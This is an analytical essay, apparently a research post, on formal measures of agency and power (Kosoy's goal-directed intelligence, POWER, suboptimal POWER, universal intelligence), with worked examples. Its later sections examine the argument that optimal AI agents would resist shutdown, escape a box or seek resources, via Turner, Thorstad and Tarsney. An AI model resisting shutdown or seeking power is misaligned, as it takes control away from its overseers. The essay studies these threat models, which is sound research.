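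Suppose that it takes 20 units to describe the goal of winning at chess and 300 to describe the rules and the opponent. If the simplest policy that wins as often as a certain chess program takes 400 units to describe, the program scores at least 400 − (20 + 300) = 80, and its uselessness at everything else doesn't lower the score. For a thermostat, it might take 10 units to describe the goal of keeping a room warm, 30 to describe the room and 15 to describe the simplest policy that does the job. This gives 15 − (10 + 30) = −25, so the goal adds nothing to a plain description of the mechanism.

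The subtraction prevents a behaviour from scoring highly just because a goal was tailored to it. Any behaviour, however pointless, is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. But describing this goal requires describing the whole behaviour, so its description is about as long as the policy's and g is close to zero.

The score depends heavily on which resources it counts. If it counted only the length of the program, chess could never give a high score, because a short program can play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end, given unlimited time. Such a program needs to contain little more than the goal, the rules and a description of the opponent. Kosoy's bounded version therefore also counts computing time and memory. It uses the logarithm of the time, so a search through 2^n possibilities adds about as much as n bits of program.

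Kosoy also defines an unbounded version of the score that ignores computing time, and claims that changing the reference machine shifts it by no more than a fixed amount. The same is true of Kolmogorov complexity, but the guarantee is more useful here because g is itself measured in bits. A shift of ten bits makes little difference to a score of 500, whereas with Υ ten bits were enough to move AIXI from the top of the scale to the bottom. Unfortunately, skill at chess adds almost nothing to an agent's score in the unbounded version.

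Penalising computation may not remove the problem entirely. A commenter on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, an overview of a mathematical approach to AI alignment, raises a similar concern about ADAM, another measure of agency. The commenter suggests that some very agentic programs might get low scores because explicit methods of optimisation are simple to write down.

Kosoy left open how hard goal-directed intelligence would be to compute. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provides algorithms for a different measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is adapted from a method for inferring goals from behaviour. This measure can be applied to one known goal or to a class of possible goals. It would help establish whether a system is pursuing paperclips at all, rather than how good it is at making them.

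## Scoring what a particular agent can achieve in a particular situation

Universal intelligence averages over so many environments that it doesn't measure how well an agent would do in one particular situation. POWER does score a single situation, but it assumes the agent follows the best possible policy, so it gives high scores to some people whom nobody would call powerful.

Optimal value accounts for chance in the environment but not for the agent's ignorance. If the lottery in the earlier example uses scratch cards, a full description of the shop includes which card wins, and a policy can depend on anything in that description. Some policy therefore picks the winning card however the shopkeeper arranges the rack. With a million cards and a prize worth 1, the optimal value is 1, but a customer choosing blindly attains a millionth on average. The gap disappears if a machine instead picks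 the winning number at random after ticket sales close, because then no policy can beat chance.

In his 2020 talk, TurnTrout imagined that a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. He suggested that some strange series of twitches would probably disable them all, because they are looking at you and human brains are not secure systems. Every optimal policy would start with those twitches and then pursue its goal, so your average optimal value is still high. Readers of the transcript disagreed about how likely such a sequence is to exist, though one cited epilepsy as evidence that it might. But whether you are powerless in front of a firing squad shouldn't depend on an undiscovered fact about soldiers' brains that you can't use.

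Babies raise a different difficulty. Every choice closes off others, and adults have already made many choices, so a baby has more possible futures than its parents do. An optimal policy could take advantage of all those futures, starting by crying in whatever way would best get adults to do what the goal required. By this measure, people lose power throughout their lives unless their gains in strength, money or position outweigh the options they give up.

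### Replacing the best policy with the agent's own

TurnTrout scored a particular person by treating her as a learning algorithm that turns a goal and a history of observations into a policy. The prisoner now scores low because her algorithm never finds the twitches, whatever goal it receives. He added that power defined this way is meaningful even in a universe where everyone has only one possible course of action, because we can still ask what the algorithm would do with a different goal.

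Turner and colleagues give a formal version. They write *pol* for a function that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best policy the agent knows about. Let V_pol(s) be the value that the agent attains from state s when it follows the policy that pol returns for the reward function R. Its *suboptimal POWER* is then

POWER_pol(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_pol(s) − R(s)]

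This is the formula for POWER with attained value in place of optimal value. The paper's version starts from the value of the next state, which gives the same result and also covers the case where γ is 1. If pol returns an optimal policy for every goal, the score is ordinary POWER. Otherwise the score is equal or lower, and the gap reflects the agent's average shortfall from optimal value.

An extra option never lowers POWER, but it can lower this score. Suppose the agent can choose between two rooms off the study, and then a third opens. POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4. But if the agent finds three rooms so confusing that half the time it settles in one at random, it scores (3/4 + 1/2)/2, or 0.625, down from 2/3 with two rooms. Similarly, the diner who is giving up alcohol can score higher at a restaurant that doesn't serve it.

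The measure has received much less attention than POWER. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) devotes a full chapter to extending his theorems to agents that don't act optimally, but again covers suboptimal POWER only in an appendix.

### An example with five end states

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with an agent at a fork. Half of its actions take it left and half take it right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches.

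The number of possible actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. If the agent tried a billion actions every second, trying them all would take a number of seconds with only nine fewer zeros. The agent will easily discover how to reach three of the end states, but it will almost certainly never find the two special actions on the right.

Suppose that rewards are uniform draws from 0 to 1, as before, and that γ is 1, so only the end state matters. An agent that knows nothing about the environment acts at random whatever its goal is, so it scores 1/2. Once it knows how to reach three end states, it goes to the best of them and scores 3/4. An agent that knows the whole environment chooses from all five and scores 5/6.

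| What the agent knows | Score at the fork | Score on the left | Score on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach three end states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The partly informed agent does better on the left, where it can choose between two end states, than on the right, where it ends up in the same place whatever its goal. The fully informed agent does better on the right, where it can choose among three end states. POWER is higher for the right branch because it is always calculated for an agent with full knowledge, so an adviser who relied on it would send the partly informed agent to the wrong branch. Stockfish's advice to human chess players had a similar fault.

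Turner and colleagues conclude that a limited agent can gain power either by improving pol, for instance by learning more about the environment, or by moving to a state where its current pol achieves more.

### Giving a trained system a new goal

After the talk, Daniel Filan asked whether real agents are functions of a goal at all. A learning algorithm such as Q-learning is one, because it turns whatever rewards it receives into a policy. But a system that such an algorithm has already trained to play an Atari game may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, and there is no obvious way to replace that goal with another.

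TurnTrout answered that dividing a person into a goal and an algorithm may not be literally accurate, but it helps us understand how people think about power. He agreed that the problem would be serious for anyone who wanted to calculate an actual system's score.

This answer is reasonable for people, because we often judge their power by imagining them with different goals. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, takes the core of an agent's power to be the capacity to obtain what it might want. His test is whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. John Stuart Mill, for example, deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it, since he would have got his way if he had wanted to.

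The score is undefined for the Atari player. If we treat the player as a fixed policy, then pol, which maps each goal to a policy, returns the same policy for every goal. When each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every fixed policy gets the same average score, so an excellent player does no better than one that presses buttons at random. We could instead let pol train a new player for each goal, but then the score would measure the training method rather than the original player.

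The paperclip maker raises the same problem here as it did for universal intelligence. If its design prevents it from pursuing anything else, its average over goals will be unremarkable, however many paperclips it can make. An AI system that follows written instructions is closer to a function that takes a goal as input, but if it refuses an instruction it could have carried out, its score will be lower for a reason unrelated to ability. We therefore need a rule for what counts as giving a system a new goal, and different rules can give the same system very different scores.

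### Which plans the agent can find

Ben Pace said that a lot seemed to depend on what counts as an "attainable" policy. He didn't know how to tell which solutions a human could find, and he saw the same problem with AI systems, which might someday become able to take much more control of the world.

TurnTrout suggested imagining an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, by Legg and Hutter's measure or a more everyday standard, and giving it many different goals. We could limit the algorithm by giving it only a certain amount of history or by stopping its search after a certain time. He said he had no clean answers yet.

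An agent's level of intelligence alone doesn't determine pol. Its history matters too, since two people can be equally intelligent when only one of them knows the combination to a safe. The time limit also matters. Suppose we reduce the number of actions in the five-state example to 1,000, and the agent already knows both end states on the left. On the right, it tries different actions at random before it learns its goal, and afterwards it uses only actions it has tried. After 500 tries, the right branch gives it an average score of about 0.646, compared with 0.667 on the left. The right branch overtakes the left after 586 tries. No natural boundary separates the plans this agent can find from those it can't, and the better branch depends on how long we let it search. Anyone who reports such a score should also report how much information and computing time the agent had.

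Philosophers have run into the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a person can do something if she has a "practically available" action and would do that thing if she tried the action. The prisoner in front of the firing squad can make each twitch, so whether she can disable the soldiers depends on whether the whole sequence is practically available to her. The encyclopedia notes that the proposal doesn't explain what makes an action practically available.

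### Power now and power later

Rob Miles asked about an agent in a box. The agent seems to gain power by getting out, but if it has already thought of a good plan for getting out, doesn't it have that power already?

TurnTrout agreed that this is a major problem with understanding power in terms of optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs can't expect its estimate of its own power to rise, because the estimate already includes everything it expects to achieve. It sees itself gaining or losing power only when something surprises it. For example, if it thought escape was too hard and somebody then let it out, it would see itself as much more powerful.

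The formula gives a more definite answer, which depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose an agent knows a sure way out of the box but will collect no reward for the next ten steps. After that, it will do as well as an agent in the study, which scores 0.667. Its score inside the box is 0.40 if γ is 0.95, 0.60 if γ is 0.99 and 0.66 if γ is 0.999. An agent that would never get out scores 0. So a patient agent with a plan has almost as much power in the box as outside it, while an impatient one has much less. If the plan might fail and leave the agent inside forever, the score falls in proportion to the chance of failure.

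If an agent has no plan today but would work one out by tomorrow, its score depends on whether pol accounts for future learning. If pol returns the best policy that the agent knows now, the agent scores 0. If the policy includes what the agent will learn, a patient agent scores nearly as much as it would outside. Turner and colleagues' informal description of pol suggests that only present knowledge counts, but a learning algorithm, as in the talk, could well include future learning.

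The baby's score depends on the same choice. A baby is almost powerless if we count only what it knows now. But if it received a goal at birth, kept it for life and learned as children do, it would spend decades pursuing that goal, and over a long enough horizon it might well score higher than its parents. I think present knowledge is the better basis for describing what someone can do today, and forecasts of what they will achieve have to include future learning.

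### Ability, opportunity and luck

The tennis player on the court had a specific ability to serve, and suboptimal POWER averages over abilities of this kind. POWER is closer to the "could" in an example about another player from *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*: "He could have smashed that lob, if he'd been any good at the smash". This sentence describes only an opportunity, and POWER scores the player's position as if he would hit the smash perfectly, because the best policy includes a perfect smash.

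The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates simple abilities from intentional ones. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in the simple sense, but an intentional ability requires some control over the result. The lottery customer is able to pick the winning card only in the simple sense. Jaster's "success view", which the encyclopedia covers, holds that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations where she intends to. On this view, the lottery customer lacks the ability to pick the winning card, but a good golfer who happens to miss an easy putt still has the ability to make it. Suboptimal POWER is also an average of successes, but it keeps the situation fixed and varies the agent's goal.

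Another of the encyclopedia's examples, from Keith Lehrer, shows a limit of this method. A man has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it. If we give him the goal of eating a red sweet, we remove what stops him, so his score will be too high. We could build the aversion into pol, but we would then have to decide which of an agent's motives count as limits on its ability. The same decision arises for an AI system that refuses instructions.

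Political theorists draw a similar distinction. *Power to and power over* (2012) explains that Peter Morriss uses "ability" for everything we could bring about if certain conditions occurred, and "ableness" for the narrower set of things we can bring about under actual conditions. Ableness is the closer match for suboptimal POWER. The article proposes dropping the word "ableness" because it means the same as "power" as the article defines it.

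People sometimes have to compete for ableness. Two customers may each have enough money for the last loaf in a shop, but only one of them can buy it. Similarly, Dowding (2008) points out in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that what money can do for its owner depends on how much everyone else has. He therefore argues, against Morriss, that reducing power to resources isn't a fallacy if we measure resources relative to other people's. Relative resources describe a person's situation better, but they still leave out differences in skill, so two heirs with equal fortunes in the same society may achieve very different things.

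Dowding also separates power from luck. *Power to and power over* quotes his definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". The ignorant agent's score of 1/2 in the five-state example is luck in this sense, because its goal has no effect on what it does. The partly informed agent scores 3/4 at the fork, so only the additional 1/4 comes from trying. A high score can therefore mean that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or that most of the goals in the distribution are easy to satisfy from where it is.

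Abizadeh argues that people who benefit without acting can have power, not just luck. His example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen work out what he wants and do it before he says a word, so he gets whatever he favours without doing anything. Suboptimal POWER misses this kind of power if we model the godfather's world as an ordinary Markov decision process, where what happens next depends on the state and the agent's action, but not on the agent's goal. We could include his wishes in the state so that the henchmen can respond to them, but then we could no longer vary his goal while keeping his situation fixed.

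## How the measures are related

All three measures come from the same quantity, V(agent, situation, goal), and for any single goal this attained value equals the optimal value minus the shortfall. Averaging over goals preserves this, as long as every average uses the same situation and the same goal distribution:

average attained value = average optimal value − average shortfall

The left side is the agent-in-situation measure, and the first term on the right is the situation measure. An agent can therefore get a low score because its position offers little or because it makes poor use of a good position. The gap between POWER and suboptimal POWER is the average shortfall times their shared scaling factor. For the partly informed agent at the fork with five end states, the gap was 5/6 − 3/4, or 1/12.

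The same subtraction works for universal intelligence, with averages over environments instead of goals. All agents face the same environments, so they have the same average optimal value. Ranking agents by universal intelligence therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average shortfall, smallest first.

Universal intelligence is also an average of agent-in-situation scores. We can group Legg and Hutter's environments so that those in each group work the same way but reward different things, like the two versions of the coin game. Within a group, the agent always starts in the same situation, but its goal varies and it has to discover the goal from its rewards. The agent's average over the group is an agent-in-situation score, and Υ combines these scores across all the groups.

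### Poor positions and poor agents

Suppose a worker receives a job and picks one tool from a workshop with k tools. The job is the goal, and it determines how useful each tool is. Let the tools' values be independent uniform draws from 0 to 1. The worker finds the best tool with probability p and otherwise grabs one at random. The best of k tools is worth k/(k + 1) on average and a random one is worth 1/2, so the worker attains

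p × k/(k + 1) + (1 − p)/2

The table compares three imaginary workers. The figures for the workshop, here and below, are original arithmetic and don't come from any published study.

| Worker | Tools (k) | Chance of finding the best (p) | Average optimal value | Average shortfall | Average attained value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
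| Cara | 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

Ben does better than Ada even though his workshop offers much less. Ada and Cara both score 0.60, but the score alone doesn't show why. Ada loses a lot by choosing badly in a well-stocked workshop, whereas Cara loses little but has only two tools.

The best way to raise a low score depends on why it is low. Ada would gain 0.30 if she learned to find the best tool every time, but only about 0.02 if she had 99 tools instead of nine. Cara would gain 0.07 from perfect training and 0.14 from moving to Ada's workshop. These figures assume that p stays the same when the number of tools changes. In practice, having more options may be more confusing, as it was with the third room off the study.

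The shortfall also depends on the situation, so it doesn't measure the agent alone. If Ada moved to a workshop with two tools, her shortfall would drop from 0.30 to 0.125 even if her skill did not improve, because choosing badly makes less difference when there is less to choose from. In the cell, where every policy gives the same result, even an agent that acts at random has no shortfall.

Leike and Hutter point out a consequence of this for learning agents. One standard for such agents requires the average shortfall to shrink towards zero over time, with each step's shortfall measured from the agent's state at that step. An agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap, a part of the environment that it can't leave. The rewards there may be very low, but the best policy is simple, and the agent's later shortfalls are small only because it can no longer reach anything better. Measuring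 the shortfall from the state the agent was in before it entered the trap would reveal the mistake.

### The average of maxima and the maximum of an average

Like POWER, Legg and Hutter's upper bound on universal intelligence combines a maximum with an average, but in the opposite order. To calculate POWER, we find the best policy for each goal and then average the results. The upper bound, which AIXI reaches, is the best average that any one policy can achieve across all environments.

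Suppose there are only two environments, with equal weight. In one, the left door leads to full reward forever and the right door to nothing, and in the other the doors are reversed. The agent chooses once, with no evidence about which environment it is in. The optimal value is 1 in both environments, so the average of the maxima is 1. But every policy averages 1/2, so the maximum of the average is 1/2, and AIXI can do no better.

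Leike and Hutter describe universal intelligence as an agent's value in a single mixed environment. It is as if an ordinary environment were chosen at random at the start, with probabilities given by the weights, and the agent were not told which. AIXI is the best policy on average over this choice, so it can still have a large shortfall in the environment that is chosen. Part of any agent's shortfall therefore comes from not knowing the environment, and even the best agent can't avoid that part.

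A policy's average result over all goals can't exceed the average of the best results for each goal, because the policy does no better on any goal than the best policy for that goal. Turner proves this for reward functions in his thesis and calls the difference the *value of reward information*. He defines it as the average optimal value minus the optimal value for the mean reward function, which gives each state its average reward across all goals. The second term is the most an agent can expect if it never learns anything about its goal. This is because a fixed policy's value is the sum of each state's visits times its reward, so averaging that value over goals gives the same result as using the average rewards.

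This is an instance of what decision analysts call the *expected value of perfect information*, the improvement in a person's expected result if she learns an uncertain fact before she chooses. Here the uncertain fact is the goal. A worker who has to pick a tool before learning the job, and never sees how useful it was, averages 1/2. If she knew the job and always found the best tool, she would average k/(k + 1). Being told the goal is therefore worth up to

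k/(k + 1) − 1/2

This is 0.17 with two tools and 0.40 with nine, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of tools grows.

Turner leaves open the question of when the value of reward information is small. It is zero in the cell, where the agent can't use the information, and small when one policy suits nearly every goal. At the restaurant that serves both fish and steak, the diner who is equally likely to want either averages 1 if she orders once she knows her taste and 0.6 if she has to order a week ahead, so knowing her taste is worth 0.4. If she were 90 per cent likely to want fish, ordering fish in advance would average 0.92, and knowing her taste would be worth only 0.08.

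*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same idea to agents that must give up some reward to observe a reward. Its algorithms estimate the value of observing a particular reward by comparing an agent that knows it with an agent that doesn't. This value depends on what else the agents know. With two tools, a worker who learns only the hammer's value can use the hammer if it is worth more than 1/2 and the other tool if it isn't. She averages 0.625, a gain of 0.125. If she already knew the other tool's value, learning the hammer's would add only 0.042. Observing a reward has no value if the agent will collect that reward whatever it does.

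### Why agents that ignore their goal score the same

When every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, all policies that neither receive the goal nor observe any reward get the same average score. To prove this, let m be the mean of the distribution. The rewards can't affect which states such a policy visits, because the policy has no information about them. At every step, then, the expected reward is m, whatever state the agent has reached. The expected total is

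m + γm + γ²m + … = m/(1 − γ)

This total doesn't depend on the policy or the starting state. Subtracting the present reward from it and multiplying the result by (1 − γ)/γ gives a score of exactly m.

Turner and colleagues apply this result to an agent that knows nothing about its environment and acts at random. It holds equally for an agent that has a perfect map and unlimited computing power but isn't told the goal. With uniform rewards, both agents score 1/2 whether they are in the study, at the poolside or in the cell.

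The proof requires only that every state's reward has the same mean, not that the rewards are independent. If the library's reward averaged 0.7 and the study's averaged 0.5, an agent in the study could score 0.7 without knowing its goal by settling in the library. Knowing which places are usually good would then be an advantage.

This result doesn't apply to universal intelligence, because its agents can observe their rewards and use them to choose what to do next. Suppose a worker doesn't know what the job is, but sees how useful each tool was after using it. She tries all nine tools once and then keeps using the best. She averages 0.5 over the first nine uses and 0.9 after that, so her overall average is 0.54 after 10 uses, 0.864 after 100 and 0.896 after 1,000.

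An agent can learn in this way only if it can recover from its mistakes. In the two-door example, it discovers which door it should have chosen only when it is too late. Leike and Hutter cite a result that, in a class of Markov decision processes where no mistake is permanent, the shortfall of the policy with the best weighted average shrinks to zero if the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes. No agent can achieve this in every computable environment.

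Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, prove a version of the equal-score result for universal intelligence. They allow rewards to range from −1 to 1 and pair each environment with a mirror image that gives the same observations but reverses the sign of every reward. They construct reference machines on which both members of each pair have the same complexity. Every program for such a machine begins with a keyword that determines whether to reverse the rewards, so reversing them doesn't make the program longer.

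An agent that ignores rewards acts the same way in both environments of a pair. Its gains in one cancel its losses in the other, so its universal intelligence is exactly zero. A chess program that plays to win without reading its reward signal scores no better than one that repeats a single action forever, because winning loses as much reward in the paired version of chess as it gains in ordinary chess. Legg and Veness used a random bit for the same purpose as this pairing when they estimated AIQ.

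An agent that consistently seeks punishment gets a negative score. Alexander and Hutter compare it to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every question right. They suggest that the score measures performance, while its absolute value measures the ability to push rewards to either extreme. A worker who always picks the worst of nine tools averages 0.10, as far below 1/2 as a worker who always picks the best is above it, and she needs to know just as much about the job.

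### Reward that the agent did not earn

In Legg and Hutter's complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, every agent attains the optimal value and has no shortfall, so an agent that does nothing scores the same as AIXI. Neither the average optimal value nor the average attained value shows what an agent contributed there.

Environments like this add the same amount to every agent's universal intelligence, so they change the scores but not the ranking. The simplest gives a reward of 1 for ever, and another gives 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter note that these two environments keep every agent's score strictly between 0 and 1. Alexander and Hutter add that, without their symmetry condition, a reference machine could give so much weight to an environment that rewards every agent regardless of what it does that no agent, not even one trying to fail, would have a negative score.

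POWER can also include reward that does not depend on the agent's choices. Suppose every goal assigns the cell a reward of 0.9, while the rewards of the study and the library are still uniform draws from 0 to 1. The cell now has a POWER of 0.9 and the study has 2/3, even though an agent in the cell still has no choices and we would more naturally call it fortunate than powerful.

One remedy is to subtract the score of the best policy that ignores the goal. The difference, which is Turner's value of reward information on POWER's scale, is 0 for the cell and 1/6 for the study. When all states have the same average reward, this lowers every state's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

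Subtracting the same baseline from a particular agent's score doesn't fully separate the agent from its situation either. Ada and Cara are both 0.10 above the baseline of 1/2. To tell them apart, we have to divide by the most that each could have gained. Ada gets 0.10 out of a possible 0.40 and Cara 0.10 out of a possible 0.17, which gives back their original probabilities, 0.25 and 0.6. This works because we described each worker's skill with a single number. A real agent's share of the possible gain would probably vary between situations, and it is undefined in the cell, where there is nothing to gain.

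### A common scale for different goals

All these averages require a common scale for different goals, as the example of paperclips and postage stamps showed. We can't find that scale by watching what an agent does. Alexander and Hutter point out that an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment would behave the same way if we multiplied every reward by the same positive number or added the same constant to each. The exception is an agent that can quit, which should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars but should leave at once if we subtract a dollar from every payment.

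Rescaling doesn't affect behaviour, but it can reverse a ranking of agents as easily as a ranking of situations. Suppose one worker scores 0.9 at carpentry and 0.3 at plumbing, while another scores 0.5 at each. With equal weights, their averages are 0.6 and 0.5. If we score plumbing from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, the averages become 1.95 and 2.75, and the second worker ranks higher.

Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1, but the best possible total can still differ between environments. If it is 1 in one environment and 0.01 in another with the same weight, the first can add a hundred times as much to an agent's score as the second.

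We could instead rescale each goal so that its worst possible result counts as 0 and its best as 1. To compare situations, we would have to use the worst and best results across all of them. If we rescaled within each situation separately, the best policy would score 1 wherever the agent had any choice, and the study would score no higher than a room with a hundred exits. Rescaling can also give a trivial goal, such as a slight preference about the colour of a door, as much influence as a matter of life and death.

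## Which measure the argument that AI will seek power needs

The argument that AI will seek power usually starts from the observation that power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard version in 2012. He held that some things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Researchers call these things *convergent instrumental goals*. Common examples are survival, resources and information.

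*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) treats the premise and conclusion of this inference as separate claims. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AI will be dangerous needs at least four claims, each supported by a different kind of evidence.

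| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some situations serve most goals better than others | A situation measure such as POWER |
| Most goals recommend moving to those situations | The share of goals for which the move is optimal |
| Trained systems do what their goals recommend | Facts about how training shapes a system's choices |
| The system succeeds | Its attained value for its own goal |

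POWER supports the claim about situations fairly well once we have chosen a goal distribution. It can't support the other three by itself.

### Better situations that are out of the way

Turner and colleagues prove that moving to a state with less POWER can be optimal for most goals. In their counterexample, rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the agent is extremely patient. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal for 1/3 of reward functions. The other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for 2/3 of them.

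In a forum post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner explains the idea with a story suggested by his co-author Rohin Shah. A school-leaver can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or she can go to trade school, which leads to a third career and still lets her attend college afterwards. Suppose she cares only about careers, the reward of each is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and she prefers to start a given career sooner. The best of three careers is worth 3/4 on average and the better of two is worth 2/3, so trade school has more POWER. But each career is equally likely to be the best one for her, so two times out of three her best career requires college, and going to trade school first would only delay her.

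Trade school comes out ahead on average because POWER depends on the size of the gains and losses. When the third career is the best, it beats the better college career by 1/4 on average. This happens a third of the time, so the average gain is 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. When a college career is the best, a very patient person loses almost nothing by going to trade school first. The share of goals doesn't depend on these amounts, so any delay, however short, counts against trade school.

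Which number predicts her choice depends on when she learns her goal. If she had to take the first step before knowing which career would suit her, trade school would be the better choice for any γ above about 0.82. At a γ of 0.95, trade school averages 0.73 and college 0.67, counting from the earliest date she could start work. If she already knows which career she wants, she will probably go straight to college. The argument about AI mostly concerns systems in this second situation, which act on their goals without sharing our uncertainty about what those goals are. The relevant number is therefore the share of goals for which an option is best, and a high average doesn't guarantee a high share.

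Turner writes that the example ended his hope of proving that agents always head for the states with the most power. What an agent does depends on where it starts, and some powerful states are too far out of its way.

### Forks, shutdown and Dreamland

In some environments, the best move for most goals is the one that leads to more POWER. Turner and colleagues prove this for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward and faces a fork between two separate sets of final destinations, where one set contains a relabelled copy of the other plus additional destinations. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The school-leaver's choice isn't one, because both schools can lead to the college careers.

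Turner and colleagues mainly apply their results to shutdown. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, whereas an agent that stays active can still reach many other states. If the agent could instead settle in any of 99 other states, and we draw every state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is the best state for one goal in a hundred. For the same reason, most reward functions in the video game Pac-Man favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents of this kind would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture that very patient ones would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

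Thorstad objects that the result depends on how the model represents shutdown. He imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state involves something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and the same kind of theorem implies that going there is the best choice for most goals. If AI systems would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated system would instead see that all of Dreamland is much the same, then we can't predict much about what it will do by counting states.

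The share of goals that favour Dreamland depends heavily on how we assign rewards to the places in it. Suppose there are 10 places to settle outside Dreamland and 100 inside. If we draw all 110 rewards independently, the best place is in Dreamland for 91 per cent of goals. If all the places in Dreamland share one reward, the figure is 9 per cent. The lamp in the library caused the same problem for POWER.

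A defender of the theorems can grant that Dreamland amounts to one option. Goals that concern the outside world would give similar rewards to different patterns inside an idle machine, but different rewards to many outcomes outside it. Under most such goals, the agent should still avoid shutdown. This seems a good reply, and Thorstad has some sympathy with it, but the argument then rests on an assumption about what goals are like rather than on the count of states.

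The theorems also treat every rearrangement of a goal's rewards alike, whereas designers choose goals for a purpose. Thorstad considers an agent who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we rearrange the moral values of these acts in every possible way, helping is best only a quarter of the time, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to harm her.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a more modest role for such results. If most possible goals favour power, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and designers struggle to check a system's goals before deploying it, then nobody should be extremely confident that a new system won't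 seek power. On this view, the share of possible goals that favour power is a starting point that evidence about training can revise. Tarsney is unsure whether reliable alignment will be difficult.

### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney also asks how much we can predict about an agent if we know almost nothing about its goals. His agent makes a finite series of choices that end in a single outcome, and its goal gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. He assumes that any given set of utilities is equally likely to be assigned to the outcomes in any order, that every pattern of utilities is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He doesn't assume that utilities are uniformly distributed or independent.

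In this model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes. The agent is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another offers and something more. If the range is wider in every direction, as it might be with more money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose that position.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that power is useful by definition if we define it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, which may make these results seem too obvious to matter. Tarsney replies that his results also show what agents will risk for power. If one position is wider than another in every direction, almost any agent in his model will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to get it. He concedes that real options rarely meet this condition, because taking one usually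 rules out something that another would have allowed.

When neither of two positions offers every option the other does, power may not rank them at all. Tarsney proves that, under his assumptions, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent is more likely to choose. We can picture his proof as a choice between two restaurants that serve each customer a random dish from the same menu of ten. At the Veto, the diner may strike out one dish, and the other nine are then equally likely. At the Boost, she may make one dish three times as likely as each of the others.

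A diner who is happy with nine dishes and hates the tenth gets an expected utility of 1 at the Veto and 0.92 at the Boost. A diner who likes only one dish gets 0.11 at the Veto and 0.25 at the Boost. The first diner would therefore choose the Veto and the second the Boost, and neither restaurant gives more power in a sense that would predict both choices.

We can rank the restaurants by averaging over goals once we choose a goal distribution. If each dish's utility is an independent uniform draw, the Boost averages 0.57 and the Veto 0.55. But if three-quarters of diners were easy to please and the rest were fussy, the Veto would have the higher average. POWER can give every state a score only because its goal distribution, chosen in advance, determines how options like these rank. Tarsney argues that ignorance of an agent's goals doesn't determine this.

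Predictions improve when one option offers almost complete control. Either diner gets a utility of 1 at a restaurant where she can order any dish. Tarsney calls the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty *absolute power*, and no position is better than this for any goal. Expected utility changes smoothly, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

How much an agent will risk for such power still depends on its goal. Suppose a diner at the Boost can gamble on being able to order whatever she likes, but gets a utility of 0 if she loses. The fussy diner should gamble if the chance of losing is below 75 per cent, and the easily pleased one only if it is below about 8 per cent. Tarsney therefore expects his results to predict more about AI systems that have a good chance of near-absolute power. They may predict little about systems in a world like the present one, where many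 agents hold some power and pursuing more is risky and rules out other things an agent may want.

### What trained systems do

A system may never make the move that is best for its goal. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems only for optimal policies, and they said that the theorems don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from a transformative AI system.

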